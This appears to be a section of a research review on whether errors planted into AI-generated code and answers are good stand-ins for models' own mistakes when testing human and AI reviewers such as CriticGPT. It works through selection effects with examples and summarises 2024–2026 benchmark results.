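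### Bugs that contractors inserted

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of computer code. OpenAI paid contractors to insert a subtle bug into each of a set of programs written by ChatGPT, and to describe the bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors were supposed to run a critic model three times on each edited program and keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

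The researchers took ChatGPT's own bugs from its ordinary training data, choosing programs that a rater had marked down while pointing out a clear problem. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed both these programs and ones with inserted bugs, typically spending about 50 minutes on each. Their reviews more often covered every clear and severe problem when the bug was ChatGPT's own. The inserted bugs were more severe on average.

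In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own bugs. The paper also gives a separate figure of 63% for CriticGPT's critiques against ChatGPT's (the two unrounded figures are 62.8% and 62.7%).

CriticGPT's smaller lead on ChatGPT's own bugs has at least two possible explanations. People were better at finding those bugs, which left less room for CriticGPT to beat them, and most of CriticGPT's training data contained inserted bugs. The second explanation has some support. Before the researchers added a search procedure that made its critiques longer, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

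### Errors that nobody caught

A collection of errors that people have caught leaves out the most convincing ones. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that their natural bugs were easier to catch partly because someone had already caught them once. The check on inserted bugs has the opposite effect, because it removes those that the critic always catches.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 60 easy and 40 hard, and any reviewer has an 80% chance of catching an easy error and a 20% chance of catching a hard one. The table shows how often a second reviewer would catch the errors in each set if the critic model had the same catch rates.

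| Set of errors | Easy | Hard | Caught by the second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 errors | 60 | 40 | 56% |
| Errors the first reviewer caught | 48 | 8 | 71% |
| Errors the first reviewer missed | 12 | 32 | 36% |
| Errors the critic missed at least once in three tries | 29 | 40 | 45% |

The last row applies the contractors' rule to the same 100 errors. An easy error passes the rule with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and a hard one with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 99%. The two ways of selecting from the same errors produce catch rates of 71% and 45%. McAleese and colleagues could therefore have found that inserted bugs were harder to spot even if their contractors had perfectly imitated ChatGPT's mistakes. This selection effect doesn't explain why the inserted bugs were more severe, so the contractors probably wrote somewhat different bugs.

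The average catch rate among errors already caught exceeds the average for all errors by the variance of the catch rates divided by their mean. Here that is 0.0864 / 0.56, or about 15 percentage points. The gap disappears only if every error is equally easy to catch, or if errors that are hard for one reviewer are no harder for the next.

The results in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) suggest that reviewers find the same bugs hard. The study took its bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the change became part of the program, and people had reported the other half afterwards. Ten models reviewed the original changes without being told that there was a bug. The table gives the share of bugs that four of the models identified in their first five comments.

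| Model | Bugs that reviewers caught | Bugs that escaped review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 23% |

All ten models did worse on the bugs that reviewers had missed, by 15 to 23 points. If the test had included only the bugs that reviewers caught, Opus 5 would have scored 80% instead of 72%. The 72% may still be too high, because the test leaves out bugs that nobody has found. The bugs came from ordinary software projects, some of them dating from 2015, so the result shows the effect of how bugs were selected, not how convincing models' own mistakes are.

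Some of ChatGPT's uncaught mistakes turned up later. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. CriticGPT also invents problems, so it may have persuaded some contractors to lower ratings that were right.

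Another way to avoid the selection problem is to use tests to identify wrong solutions. In a smaller experiment, McAleese and colleagues sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard competition programming problems and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and critiques from a model did not significantly improve it. With enough sampling, the researchers could collect ChatGPT's own mistakes that people struggled to tell from correct solutions.

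### Matched comparisons from 2026

The cleanest comparison of planted errors with models' own errors comes from hardware design. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models whether modules written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, met their specifications. For 42 designs, the benchmark included a correct module, a faulty one that a language model had written while trying to solve the task, and a faulty one made by changing a single operator in the correct module. A simulation confirmed which modules were faulty, so no person had to notice the bugs first.

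The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%), and ten of the 12 reviewers missed more real bugs than planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes one visible token, while a model's own bug is in code that the model generated to look right.

The specification was the same for both kinds of bug, so the difficulty of the question can't explain this gap, though it might explain the gap between open and assigned consultancy in Kenton and colleagues' study. However, the misses are few, and on the full set of 114 designs, a single weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, accounts for 30 of the 59 misses. A model can also have a low miss rate because it rejects too many modules. GPT-4.1 missed under 2% of the bugs on the full set but rejected 59% of the correct modules, and GPT-4.1 mini rejected 54% of them.

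Mislabelled items can distort the results for a model's own mistakes here too. Six modules with correct logic had failed their tests because of quirks in the simulation, and they accounted for half of the apparent misses until Mahmud removed them. Most reviewers had seemed to miss 30% to 50% of one code generator's bugs, which looked like a blind spot, but all of those apparent misses came from three of the six modules.

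Other comparisons are less well matched. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, tested five models on 100 planted bugs and 50 real bug fixes from open-source projects. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of bugs found with the share of reports that were correct. The best model scored 0.85 on planted bugs and 0.07 on real ones. But the planted bugs were in changes of at most 40 lines, with a median of 5, while 48 of the 50 real changes were longer than 50 lines. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of planting a bug from the effect of the change's length. The researchers also located each real bug automatically from the lines its fix had changed, so some of the marked lines may have contained no bug.

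*DataTrace* (2026) suggests the opposite, that planted errors are harder to catch. Three models had to find the cause of a fault in a data pipeline, a series of programs that process data. GPT-5 named the right cause for 70% of the natural faults and 43% of the planted ones, and GPT-5 mini did so for 45% and 19%. GPT-4o mini rarely succeeded with either. The study had only ten natural faults, and each model tried each one twice. All ten had a known fix, so someone had already found the cause, and the selection problem may account for much of the difference.

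### Planted errors can be too easy or too hard

Researchers have wide control over how hard planted errors are to catch, and they can also affect the difficulty unintentionally. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning to 50 people. They planted errors because natural ones are hard to control across six formats. They also kept only questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six, which left 27 of 140. The errors therefore appeared in solutions to questions that were easy for the model, where readers may also have noticed them more easily.

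When a model plants an error, the surrounding text can give it away. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a model inserted contradictions into research papers to test automatic reviewers. Human raters judged 50 of the contradictions and found that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. The researchers argue that these flaws should have made their test easier, but the automatic reviewers still did poorly.

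Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) say on the *FindTheFlaws* project page that they designed most of the flaws in their collection to be hard to detect. The collection covers medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. The errors in the medical set are real mistakes that models made on questions chosen for their difficulty. Experts wrote the flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions, and models wrote those for the theorem-based mathematics and science set.

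The medical set gives a rare measure of how well an expert catches a model's own mistakes. One clinician reviewed 222 solutions, of which 160 were flawed, and correctly described the error in only 34% of the flawed ones. The best model did so in 80%. The clinician's F1 score for recognising correct solutions was 0.55, compared with 0.44 for accepting every solution. These mistakes are semi-natural, so they are probably harder to spot than an average mistake by the same models, and a group of clinicians might have done better.

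In the other two sets, the best models identified 69% of the expert-written flaws and 87% of the flaws in the theorem set. The sets cover different subjects, so these figures don't show which way of making flaws is closer to real mistakes. Recchia and colleagues caution that introduced flaws are always somewhat artificial.

Planted errors are also usually confined to one place, because researchers want to know whether the reviewer found the right one. OpenAI notes that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer. Some real mistakes involve no wrong step. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) gives the example of a model that counts the sites in one state that hold a chemical. Its query is valid and its arithmetic is correct, but it returns 2 instead of 213 because the organisation stopped filling in the location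 column years ago. The example is illustrative, but such an error would be hard to produce by altering one step of a correct solution.

Labelling errors like these requires experts, which is a large part of why researchers plant errors instead. For *OptArgus* (2026), a system that checks mathematical models of planning problems, researchers had 13 language models each attempt the same 484 problems. Experts labelled each of the 6,292 outputs only as a whole, because more detailed labels would have taken far more work.

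### Learning from planted errors

If planted errors were good substitutes for real ones, training a model to catch planted errors should also teach it to catch real ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles, using three open models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In a fifth of the worked solutions used for training, they replaced up to four steps with wrong ones. They followed each wrong step with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

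The researchers had studied the models' real errors and built a generator to imitate them. To check it on multiplication, they took 100 solutions in which each model had made a mistake and generated 10,000 candidate errors for each. The generator reproduced the model's exact wrong step in 95% to 99% of cases.

The trained models still recognised planted errors much more often than natural errors, the kind they make themselves. On multiplication, Gemma recognised 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones. Qwen recognised 100% and 78%, but it corrected 99% of the planted errors and only 40% of the natural ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time. On Sudoku, where the 95% to 99% coverage figures don't apply, Qwen recognised 94% of the planted errors and 8% of the natural ones.

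Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to context. Their generator can put a wrong carry into any suitable sum, whereas a model's own mistakes come from weaknesses that may also lead it to approve the result. They also asked language models to write the errors, but the models often produced implausible ones or admitted that they were making a mistake, much as Khan and colleagues' debaters sometimes conceded.

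Detectors that use a model's internal activity have a related problem. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that running a model over a prewritten answer, instead of letting it write its own, raised the AUROC of some detectors of false statements by up to 0.43, where guessing scores 0.5. The probe that did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' RLHF-trained model may have failed for a similar reason.

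Training on planted errors can still help. When McAleese and colleagues left the inserted bugs out of CriticGPT's training, it became much worse at finding both inserted bugs and ChatGPT's own mistakes. CriticGPT probably learned something more general than how to recognise a set of faulty sums, because it is based on GPT-4, which is far larger than the models in the multiplication experiment, and because people wrote bugs to suit each program. CriticGPT also reviewed finished programs, while the smaller models had to notice errors partway through their own calculations.

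Persuasion experiments increasingly use models as judges, and these judges could have the same difficulty. A judge that has learned to reject assigned wrong answers may do much worse on a model's own mistakes, particularly if the judge is a copy of that model.
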